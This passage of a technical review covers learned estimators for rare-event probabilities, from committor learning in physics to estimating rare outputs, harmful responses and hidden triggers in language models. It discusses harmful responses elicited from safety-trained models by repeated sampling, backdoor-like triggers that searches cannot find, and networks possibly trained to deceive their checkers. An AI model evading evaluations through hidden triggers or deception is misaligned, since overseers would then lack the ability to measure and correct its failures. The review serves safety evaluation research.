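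2. Use it as the score function for splitting, or to build a proposal for importance sampling.
3. Run the simulations and compute new labels, or keep the weighted paths themselves as training data.
4. Retrain the estimator on the enlarged dataset and return to step 2.

The cross-entropy method is a small version of this loop, but it usually starts from scratch for each instance, whereas a network can apply what it learned from one starting state to another. The first round is the hardest because it may produce no hits to learn from, and the methods below differ most in how they deal with this problem.

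### Alternating learning with splitting

In a paper dated July 2026, Pigeon and colleagues start with only the definitions of A and B. They simulate a few short paths near each set, train a first network on them, and use it as the score function for splitting. In each round they run splitting from A to B and from B to A. They cut all the resulting paths, successful or not, into pieces of 400 time steps, give each piece the weight that splitting assigned to its path, and retrain the network on the pieces.

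The network never sees a probability label. Its loss comes from Itō's formula, the chain rule for random processes. Pigeon and colleagues study particles that slide downhill in an energy landscape while random kicks push them about. For such a process, the committor changes along a path only because of the kicks:

χ(end) − χ(start) = √(2/β) ∫ ∇χ · dW,

where β is the inverse temperature, ∇χ is the slope of the committor and dW stands for the kicks. The simulator generated the kicks, so it can compute the right-hand side for any candidate function. The loss is the average squared difference between the two sides, with the function set to 0 in A and 1 in B.

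Training on Itō's formula removes most of the label noise discussed in earlier sections. If the training target is whether a path reached B, the target is always 0 or 1, so even a perfect network has some loss. The two sides of Itō's formula agree on every path, apart from a small error due to the time steps, so a perfect network has almost no loss. The formula also has a version for logarithms, with an extra term that cancels the downward pull of the logarithm, so a network trained on it avoids the bias of the ordinary log-squared loss. Pigeon and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm to keep it finite, and they choose it using prior knowledge of the smallest probabilities of interest.

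They first compared losses without the loop on the Müller–Brown potential, a standard two-dimensional test landscape. With 16,000 training configurations, the new loss gave slightly smaller errors than three established ones, and the logarithmic version did best. They did not fully tune the established methods, so the difference is weak evidence that the new loss is better.

Pigeon and colleagues tested the loop on another two-dimensional landscape, in which the route between the two lowest valleys is Z-shaped. The loop converged after four rounds, with 60,000 path pieces in the final training set. They then made ten splitting runs of 100 paths in each direction with each of three score functions. The table shows the average estimates with 95% confidence intervals, in units of 10⁻⁷.

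| Score function | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along a straight line from start to target | 0.34 ± 0.66 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Learned committor | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Committor computed on a fine mesh | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 1.0 |

The landscape is symmetric, so the true probability is the same in both directions. The straight-line score gave estimates about 16 and 57 times too low, with confidence intervals that excluded the true probability. Estimates from the learned committor agreed with those from the nearly exact one. The learned committor's intervals imply that single runs varied by 36% to 39%, close to the 38% that the ideal formula gives for 100 paths at this probability. Ten runs measure this spread only roughly, but a better score seems to offer little further improvement.

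These results are for two-dimensional problems, which can be solved on a fine mesh without learning. Pigeon and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of method and leave chemical reactions to later papers. Computing the loss also requires a record of every random kick and the slope of the network at every time step, so the method doesn't suit a simulator that only returns outcomes.

### Learning a score from a few observed transitions

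For the first round, Lucente and colleagues simulate the process until it has made a few transitions from A to B by itself, and estimate the committor from the recording. Their method comes from an old idea in weather forecasting, which is to find past days that resemble today and see what followed them. For each recorded state, they find the 150 most similar recorded states and assume that the process could move next to any of the states that followed these 150. This defines a random walk on the recorded states, and they compute its committor by solving a set of linear equations.

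The simpler alternative is to label each recorded state 1 or 0, according to which set the process reached next, and average over similar states. On a six-variable model of the atmosphere, the random-walk method's mean squared error was roughly a tenth of the simpler method's once the recording contained about five transitions. The random walk gets more information from the same recording because it can join the beginning of one path to the end of another, while the simpler method uses only the outcome of each state's own path.

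They tested the learned committor as a score function for splitting on two systems, with one pass of the loop. The first was a landscape with two routes between its main valleys. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates as a multiple of the ideal value, and the number of paths needed for a given accuracy, which is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

| Score function | Standard deviation, relative to ideal | Paths needed, relative to ideal |
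|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| Distance from the starting valley | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Learned from 21 transitions | 1.12 | 1.25 |

The learned score saved a modest number of paths, but the more important gain was a more accurate average estimate. Even averaged over thousands of runs, the estimated probability was slightly too low when horizontal position was the score and slightly too high when distance was, probably because each favoured one of the routes. With the learned score, the average agreed with direct simulation when each run had at least 250 paths.

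The quality of the learned score depended on the number of transitions in the recording used to train it. With two transitions, the standard deviation was about 1.6 times the ideal, worse than with either hand-made score. With up to six, the learned score was better or worse than the hand-made ones depending on the recording, and with eight or more it was consistently better. A recording with one transition can contain only one of the two routes.

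The second system was the six-variable atmospheric model, which switches between a strong eastward jet and a blocked, meandering flow. Here too, a score learned from very few transitions could be worse than a simple hand-made one, but a score learned from 38 transitions was better, with a standard deviation about 1.2 times the ideal. Lucente and colleagues do not claim that this toy model is realistic, but they note that splitting has already worked on full climate models when someone knew a good score function. It is an open question whether a learned score would work on those models, because similar past states are hard to find when the state has many variables.

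Waiting for transitions also limits how rare the event can be. Direct simulation produced transitions in a reasonable time in both test systems, but at p = 10⁻⁹ it would produce none to record. Labeling would then have to start from both ends, as Pigeon and colleagues do, or from an easier version of the problem.

If a learned score is a plain average over the nearest recorded states, it is constant over small patches of space. Many paths then have the same score, and splitting has to remove them all together, which sometimes leaves none. Lucente and colleagues gave closer states more weight so that the score would vary smoothly.

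### Better sampling and the learner's error

In the methods above, the learned committor improves the labels or the paths. Better sampling also makes the training itself more accurate, as Rotskoff, Mitchell and Vanden-Eijnden (2020) show in *Active Importance Sampling for Variational Objectives Dominated by Rare Events*. They consider a network that trains by gradient descent on fresh random samples at every step. The noise in the samples keeps the network from settling exactly at the minimum of its loss. For large batches and a small learning rate, the average excess loss is approximately

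αV/(4n),

where α is the learning rate, n is the number of samples per batch and V is the variance of the gradient from one sample, added up over the network's parameters. Halving V therefore helps as much as doubling the batch. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the gradient's variance is proportional to the relative variance of the labels, so the formula gives another reason to expect that one precise label is worth several rough ones. It assumes that training has come close to a local minimum, and it doesn't cover whether that minimum is a good one.

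The best sampling distribution for this purpose is the original one multiplied by the size of the gradient, but it is hard to sample from. Rotskoff and colleagues instead divide the range of the current committor, from 0 to 1, into about ten windows, draw the same number of states from each, and reweight them. The states that fall in each window change as the network improves.

Rotskoff and colleagues tested this on the Müller–Brown landscape, using a loss based on the average squared slope of the committor. Nearly all of that average comes from the narrow region between the valleys, which the process seldom visits. The network learned the committor well with the windows, but failed with the same total number of samples from one ordinary simulation. The method also found the expected transition pathway in a system with 144 variables. They say they did not thoroughly investigate systems with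 several pathways, where a loop of this kind is most likely to go wrong.

In *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replace the windows with a normalizing flow. After each round of training, they fit the flow to the regions where the current committor is steep and draw new training points from it. For large molecules, points drawn this way are often physically impossible arrangements of atoms, so the method first compresses the molecule's description to a few variables and samples those.

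### Failure predictors from weaker agents

In an earlier example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) estimated the probability that a trained AI agent fails when its starting conditions are random. One agent drove a simulated car on a randomly shaped track and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing, starting from a random pose. The typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had taken fewer than 300,000.

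Failure was binary, so there was no gradual score to guide the cross-entropy method or splitting. Uesato and colleagues instead used failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, recorded during training. They trained a network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration by the agent. To choose starting conditions for the final agent, they used the network's predictions with the stage set to the end of training and exploration set to zero.

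To find a failure, they drew thousands of random starting conditions before each episode and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. Finding a failure took a median of 5 episodes for driving and 33 for the humanoid, compared with about 1,000 and 110,000 with random starts. The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

Estimating the probability of failure is harder, because the estimate has to include every kind of failure. Let f(x) be the original density of the starting condition, q(x) the proposal and r(x) the probability that the agent fails from x. Chance during the episode also affects the outcome, so one run from x returns 1 with probability r(x) and 0 otherwise. The second moment of a single weighted draw is

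S = ∫ f(x)² r(x)/q(x) dx.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S is at least (∫ f(x)√r(x) dx)², and it equals this minimum when q(x) is proportional to f(x)√r(x). The best proposal therefore weights f(x) by the square root of the failure probability r(x). If the starting condition fully determines the outcome, r(x) is always 0 or 1, so the square root makes no difference and this is the usual zero-variance proposal.

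Sampling in proportion to r itself gives the same variance as naive sampling if every start has some chance of failure, because S equals p in both cases. Suppose one start in 10,000 fails half the time and the rest fail once in 100,000 episodes. The relative variance per draw is then about 16,700 for both methods, compared with 2,900 for sampling in proportion to the square root of r. Sampling in proportion to r rarely uses the safer starts, so when one of them does fail, its weight is very large.

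The predictor's relative values across situations matter more than their overall scale, for the same reason as in the walker example. If every prediction is a thousand times too high, the proposal and the weights are unchanged because the proposal is rescaled to integrate to one. This is why data from weaker agents is useful. If an early agent fails a thousand times as often as the final one but in the same situations, a network can learn about a thousand times as fast from the early agent's data which situations are dangerous. That data gives little information about how often the final agent fails, but the new simulations provide it. The method does not work if the final agent fails in new ways.

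Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes for driving instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains were far smaller than the gains for finding one failure. They argue that the predictor must have covered every kind of failure, because neglecting one would have made the variance very large. That argument is not enough by itself, because the measured variance can miss a neglected region. Their comparison with up to 20 million naive episodes is better evidence, although a method that always missed half of the failures could still pass a test that allows a factor of three.

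### Self-confirming errors

Using the estimator to guide its own labeling can preserve its errors. If its prediction for some region is too low, the label maker samples that region less and finds fewer hits there, so training on the new labels doesn't raise the next estimator's prediction.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of starting state, both with a true probability of 10⁻³. The estimator is right about the first kind but predicts 10⁻⁹ for the second. Under the square-root rule, only about one draw in 1,000 goes to the second kind. If a label for the overall probability p is made from 10,000 draws, about ten go to the second kind, and there is a 99% chance that none of those is a hit. The label is then typically half of p. In the other 1% of cases, a single hit has a weight of about 500 and makes the label about 50 times too high, which keeps the average label at exactly p.

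About 100 of 10,000 such labels would be very high, and training with a loss that fits the mean label could use them to correct the estimator. Using a log-squared loss, capping the labels or deleting outliers would prevent this correction and reinforce the error. If the estimator's prediction for the second kind is 10⁻¹⁵ instead, there is a 90% chance that the whole set contains no hit of that kind, in which case no loss can correct the estimator. If the prediction is exactly zero, the label maker never samples those states and the labels are biased.

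Training on paths instead of labels doesn't remove the danger. A function that is zero everywhere outside B satisfies Itō's formula perfectly on any dataset in which no path reaches B. Pigeon and colleagues avoid this by also starting paths at B. But they decide when to stop the loop by comparing successive networks only at states on successful paths from earlier rounds. A route that no round has sampled can't affect this comparison, so agreement between rounds is no evidence that the route doesn't exist.

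The danger is smaller when hits are common enough to correct a poor start. In the two-route landscape of Lucente and colleagues, splitting estimates of the probability agreed with direct simulation even when the scores were learned from a single transition, although the average duration of the transitions was wrong. Each run used 1,000 paths, and the event was only moderately rare.

### Floors, fresh starts and naive checks

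The simplest protection is again the defensive proposal, which draws a minimum share of the sample from the original distribution. In the example with two kinds of starting state, a 10% share would put about 500 of the 10,000 draws in the neglected half. About 40% of labels would then include at least one hit from that half, and the weight of each such hit would fall from 500 to about 10. The error would probably disappear within a few rounds.

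For a probability of 10⁻⁹, draws from the original distribution find nothing, so the floor has to be applied to the predictions instead. Uesato and colleagues suggest raising the predictions to a power below one half when they may be too low, which spreads the draws more evenly. Their humanoid predictor also shifts its prediction towards one half when a starting pose is unlike anything in the training data, so unfamiliar poses get many draws. Wang and colleagues keep part of the initial sample in the training set, so that the network doesn't train only on points selected using its own predictions. The equal windows of Rotskoff and colleagues guarantee samples at every level of the predicted committor, but they give less protection when a dangerous region has a prediction near zero, because that region shares the lowest window with all the states that really are safe.

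Uesato and colleagues also propose running naive sampling alongside the guided method and using the naive estimate if it finds several failures. This never takes more than twice as many episodes as naive sampling alone. But choosing between the two estimates after seeing the results biases training labels. If the rule uses the naive label whenever naive sampling finds at least three failures, and the expected number is two, the average label is 27% too high, because the rule keeps naive labels only when they are high. Fixing each method's share of the draws in advance and weighting all the draws by the mixture avoids this bias.

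A fresh start means running the whole loop again with new initial data and a new network, or with a hand-made score function in the first round. If two loops disagree, at least one has missed something. Agreement is stronger evidence when the loops began from independent data, because two loops that learned from the same single transition will probably favour the same route.

Held-out naive samples are the most direct check, and they are more useful for a committor than for unrelated systems. Rotskoff and colleagues picked 100 states at each of several predicted levels, such as 0.1 and 0.2, ran ordinary simulations from them and counted how many reached B first. This takes little computation because the predicted probabilities are not small. Naive simulations are also worth running from states with very low predictions, chosen without the estimator's help. In the example above, 3,000 runs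 from the neglected kind of state would have a 95% chance of producing a hit, and a hit would rule out a prediction of 10⁻⁹ for practical purposes. However, 3,000 runs are too few to distinguish 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻¹².

Counting hits is a better test here than an overall score. Lucente and colleagues judge their committors by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. But predicting 10⁻⁹ where the true probability is 10⁻³ raises the expected score by only 10⁻⁶, so a committor could have an excellent Brier score and still direct the sampling away from a dangerous region.

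## Labels for the behaviour of neural networks

ARC's work suggests a learning problem in which each instance consists of a network, an input distribution and an event, and the label is an estimate of the event's probability. Several groups have made such labels, first for small networks and in 2026 for ordinary language models. Their quality depends mostly on whether a search can find examples of the event.

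### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested methods for making labels on three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. It outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" uses eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code ending in a colon, English words and Spanish text. Inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and the token at each position is independent of the others. The event is that the network outputs a particular target token. Each token's probability was measured by running each network on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counting how often the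 token came out. For each network and distribution, 256 targets were then picked at random from the tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Hexadecimal strings gave only 159 such tokens on the two-layer network and 135 on the four-layer one, so all of them were used. This produced about 5,900 instances with known probabilities. Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) network runs.

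Two of their four methods are importance samplers, which tilt the input distribution towards inputs that raise the target's logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) tilts each position separately. If f_i is the original distribution of the token at position i, the proposal is

q_i(x) ∝ f_i(x) e^(s_i(x)/T),

where s_i(x) estimates how much putting token x at position i raises the target's logit, and T controls the strength of the tilt. The estimate comes from the gradient of the logit, averaged over inputs from recent proposals. The method draws 256 inputs, updates the scores and repeats this 256 times, then averages the estimates from all the batches. Each batch comes from a proposal that depends only on earlier batches, so the label is unbiased.

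ITGIS works poorly if the logit depends on combinations of tokens, for example if it is high only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input. Its proposal is proportional to f(x)e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit. A Markov chain samples from this proposal by replacing one token at a time, using the gradient to choose candidate replacements. The constant that makes the proposal sum to one is unknown, so Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same draws, which makes the label self-normalised and therefore biased.

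The other two methods estimate the probability without searching for inputs that trigger the event. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, measures the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates from the gap's mean and spread. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. It splits each activation vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder uncorrelated with that part. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real activation vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The label is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

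QLD needs only about 1/√p samples, or 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹, if the two parts contribute equally to the event, but it needs 1/p, like naive sampling, if one part alone determines whether the event happens. It is also biased if the parts are uncorrelated but not independent. Wu and Hilton found that larger samples improved QLD only up to a point, and that it stayed worse than the importance samplers.

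### The ranking and the zeros

The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions. The constant stands for naive sampling, which rarely gives a useful estimate at these probabilities.

| Network | Best constant | Gaussian difference | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
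| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers did best, but their labels were still rough. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or about four times too low. ITGIS got worse as the networks got deeper, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger networks being further from linear. These losses are averages, and they varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer network, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that pair letters with words, but 2.19 for Spanish text.

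Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates before computing these scores, because many were zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. They replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss against the brute-force probabilities. They did this separately for each method, network and distribution, and scored each token using a fit to the other tokens. Every zero becomes the same small number b, so the corrected estimates still don't distinguish between tokens the search failed to find. Someone making labels for a new network wouldn't have the brute-force probabilities needed for this fit.

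Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid the correction with a loss that stays finite at zero. For true probability p and prediction q, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and a small positive ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. At α = 1.5, predictions that are too high or too low by the same factor get roughly equal penalties.

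Parulekar and Liu also propose a new method for making labels, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. The score function is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score passes zero. Samples can't move freely among real activations, because those come only from real inputs, so Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and sample from that. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the true probability even if the splitting is perfect. They traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings to poorly fitted tails.

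On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, whether QLD or splitting did better depended on the loss. Splitting had the lower squared error on logarithms for all three networks. QLD did better under the Itakura–Saito loss, because its estimates tend to be too high and that loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates. A learner would therefore pick up different biases depending on which method produced its labels.

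### Rare responses from language models

In Wu and Hilton's experiment, the input is random and the output is one token. Most language models are instead used with a given prompt and a long response chosen partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a fixed query. They first show that such responses are more common than a single test suggests. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training, gave harmful responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random responses per query, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the queries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

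Angell and colleagues use an altered version of the model, which produces harmful responses more often, as the proposal distribution. Both versions assign a probability to every token, so the importance weight of a response is easy to compute. To keep the weights moderate, they make the altered model resemble the original as much as possible. They choose its settings with the cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the queries, then use the same proposal for every query. They report that this matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

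The brute-force estimates used 10,000 responses per query, so at p = 10⁻⁴ they contain one hit on average and have a relative error of 100%. They are a good check only for probabilities above about 10⁻³. Another model classifies responses as harmful or not, and its false positives could inflate the smallest labels, the same risk as in the road-network study.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use Markov chains instead of an altered model. They study a small model trained on children's stories and estimate how often its 100-token continuations of one prompt are unusually hard to read. Each step of the chain cuts the current story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule favours extreme readability scores, more strongly at each of ten stages. A method from chemistry then combines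 the samples from all the stages and corrects for this bias.

With about 400 million generated tokens, this method gave estimates orders of magnitude further into the tail than 4.2 million directly sampled stories, which took about as many tokens. It also gives probabilities for a range of thresholds at once, which is useful for a training set. But doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by almost their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust those only to an order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually, and they note that a property that is almost always zero would need a smoother substitute.

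Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a form of splitting to partly written responses. Every few tokens, they group responses that seem about equally likely to reach the event. They then copy or delete responses until each group has about the same number, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. As in other splitting on paths, the grouping affects the label's variance but not its average.

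In the main test, a small model continues a story and the event is a toxic continuation, which has probability p ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each label used 14,336 samples. Groups based on the toxicity score alone gave labels with more than twice the variance of naive sampling. The best version started with groups based on the model's activations and later switched to the toxicity score, and its labels had roughly half the variance of naive sampling. Only 3% of them were zero, compared with an expected 84% or so for naive sampling. The typical label was therefore much better, but a single label still had a relative error of about 160%.

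Liu and colleagues also tested the method of Angell and colleagues on this problem. Based on the spread they report, its variance was about 1.6 times that of naive sampling, although the original study found large gains. The two studies involved different models, events and teams, but the result suggests that anyone making labels this way should check the proposal on each new kind of instance.

The difference between the methods was clearer when Liu and colleagues reused the samples for a broader event. After sampling for a strict definition of toxicity, they lowered the threshold until the event was almost seven times as likely. Estimates from the two proposal-based methods were about 60% too low, because their proposals rarely produced the newly included responses. The splitting estimates differed from the reference by 1% to 14%. Splitting is therefore the safer choice when one set of samples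 is used to label several versions of an event.

### Events that no search can find

Importance sampling and splitting both need to reach the event before they can give a positive label. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes importance sampling at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the behaviour. It also creates a selection problem in the training set, because the useful labels all come from events that a search can find, and the learner has to extrapolate to the rest.

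Suppose two networks read uniformly random tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, and each misbehaves if the last two tokens are a particular pair, which has probability 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the first network, each correct token raises the logit of the bad output, so a search can find the tokens one at a time and the label is accurate. In the second, the logit rises only when both tokens are correct, so finding one doesn't guide the search towards the other. The search then needs billions of attempts to find the pair, and the label is almost always zero.

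When the search misses a network's hidden trigger, it estimates the probability of misbehaviour as zero. Discarding these zeros removes such networks from the training set, while keeping them teaches the learner that such networks never misbehave. Testing on held-out labels made by the same search would not reveal the mistake. One could instead build networks with hidden triggers of known probability and label them without simulation. This would put such networks into the training set, but the hidden triggers in real networks may look very different from planted ones.

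Wu and Hilton use SHA-256 as an example of a case where search is hopeless but the probability is easy to estimate. SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

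Splitting doesn't help here, even with a gradual score such as the number of leading zeros in the output. Any change to the input scrambles the whole output, so a modified copy of a good input is no more likely than a fresh one to score well.

A learner could still get the right answer by extrapolation. Naive sampling with 65,536 draws can label the event that the first k bits are all zero for k up to about 10, where it expects 64 hits. These labels halve with each extra bit, and continuing the pattern to k = 256 gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. But if someone altered the function to output all zeros whenever the input begins with a secret 64-bit password, the true probability at k = 256 for random input bits would be about 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which is 2¹⁹² times the extrapolated value. The labels up to k = 10 would look the same. Extrapolation works for the original function because it has no such special inputs,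 but a learner can't tell from the labels whether a function has them. A learner that also read the function's code might notice the password check, but it would need to have learned how such a check affects the probability.

### Estimates without samples

Wu and colleagues calculate how a network transforms its whole input distribution, without searching. They study networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how a distribution differs from a normal one. The third-order cumulants capture skewness.

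This works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its input is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling as n grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and their experiments support the result for more common ones.

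The rare-event test used networks of width 256 and estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeded 3. The calculation took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times smaller than that many samples can detect, its relative error was under 30%. Naive sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000%. The method beat every alternative tested down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. At still smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

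Repeating the calculation gives the same estimate, so any error in these labels is a bias rather than sampling noise. A learner can average out this bias only to the extent that it differs in direction from network to network. However, the method doesn't favour events that are easy to find.

Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. This is its main limitation, because training gives weights a structure that random weights lack. They don't yet know how to extend the method to trained networks, or to inputs known only from examples, such as ordinary text. Accuracy also falls with depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling with the same amount of computation.

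### Trusting behaviour nobody has seen

According to a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, the principle behind this work is never to assume that a system's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. On this view, a low average loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low loss on other inputs. The principle also applies to every part of a network and to anything computed from it. Training may have shaped the network to look good on the inputs people check, and perhaps to deceive those people.

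His example is the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The average score of 1,000 random numbers might easily be 0.03 by chance, and sampling would then give 0.03 as the estimate for all the numbers. The alternative is to start by assuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated, so that each checked number changes only its own share of the total. This gives an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is much closer to the truth. The assumption could be wrong, but he expects that there would then be a structural reason, which an estimator could take into account.

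A learned estimator breaks this rule because it relies on new networks resembling those in its training set. The researcher also raises a difficulty for any method that examines only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If a network's weights could hide a behaviour in this way, no learner could infer the behaviour's probability from the weights. He proposes observing the network's structure as it forms during training.

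The opposite view is that simpler tools are already useful. Repeated sampling can produce many of the harmful responses that Angell and colleagues studied without a secret trigger, and importance sampling can make measuring them much faster. In Wu and Hilton's tests, methods that search for triggers did better than methods that extrapolate from activations. Searching also finds examples of the failure, which developers can add to the training data.

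These positions largely concern different failures. For failures that happen by chance in ordinary use, sampled labels seem good enough to learn from, and brute force can check some of them. The objection to sampled labels seems right for a trigger that someone has hidden, or that a deceptive model responds to, since the labels would be the same with or without the trigger. But the alternative, using a network's structure to improve the estimate, is far from ready. The ARC researcher says that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to do this.

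### Testing a learned estimator

None of these studies trains a model to predict an event's probability from a description of the network and the event, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a model. Two of them do something similar on a small scale. Wu and Hilton fit a three-parameter correction, ax^c + b, to brute-force probabilities and use it to improve poor estimates. Angell and colleagues fit a curve to the highest of their query-level estimates and use it to forecast the average and worst risk on unseen queries. Their forecast applies to a population of queries, not to individual ones. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift a query's probability by several orders of magnitude, which would make it difficult to predict which queries are dangerous.

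Wu and Hilton's 5,900 instances could serve as a test set for a learned estimator. One brute-force run counts every output token at once, so 24 runs cover all the combinations of network and distribution. But the counts are noisy at the rare end:

| True probability | Expected hits in 2³² draws | Relative error of the measured probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,900 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,290 | 1.5% |
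| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 5% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

Choosing targets by their measured probabilities also favours tokens whose counts happen to be high, which is the selection bias described earlier. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of getting the five hits it needs to reach 10⁻⁹. Using half the draws to choose the targets and the other half to score them avoids this bias.

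Another check, like the committor tests described earlier, groups instances by the learner's prediction and compares predicted with actual hits in each group. It can test predictions too small to check one at a time. For 1,000 instances with predictions of 10⁻¹⁰, 2³² draws per instance should give about 430 hits in total. If there are several thousand hits, the predictions are too low on average, and the counts for each instance show whether a few are responsible.

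The choice of held-out instances matters as much as their number. Estimating the probabilities of new tokens is much easier for a network and input distribution that the learner has already seen than for a new network. A learned estimator should therefore be tested on networks and distributions that were absent from its training set. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of their eight distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

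The same data could also be used to measure the selection problem directly. The learner would be trained only on tokens for which importance sampling gave a positive label, then tested on tokens for which importance sampling gave zero but brute force found hits. Good predictions on the test tokens would show that the learner can extrapolate from events a search can find to some that it misses. But every test event would have occurred at least a few times in 4.3 billion random inputs, and a well-hidden trigger might never appear in that many.
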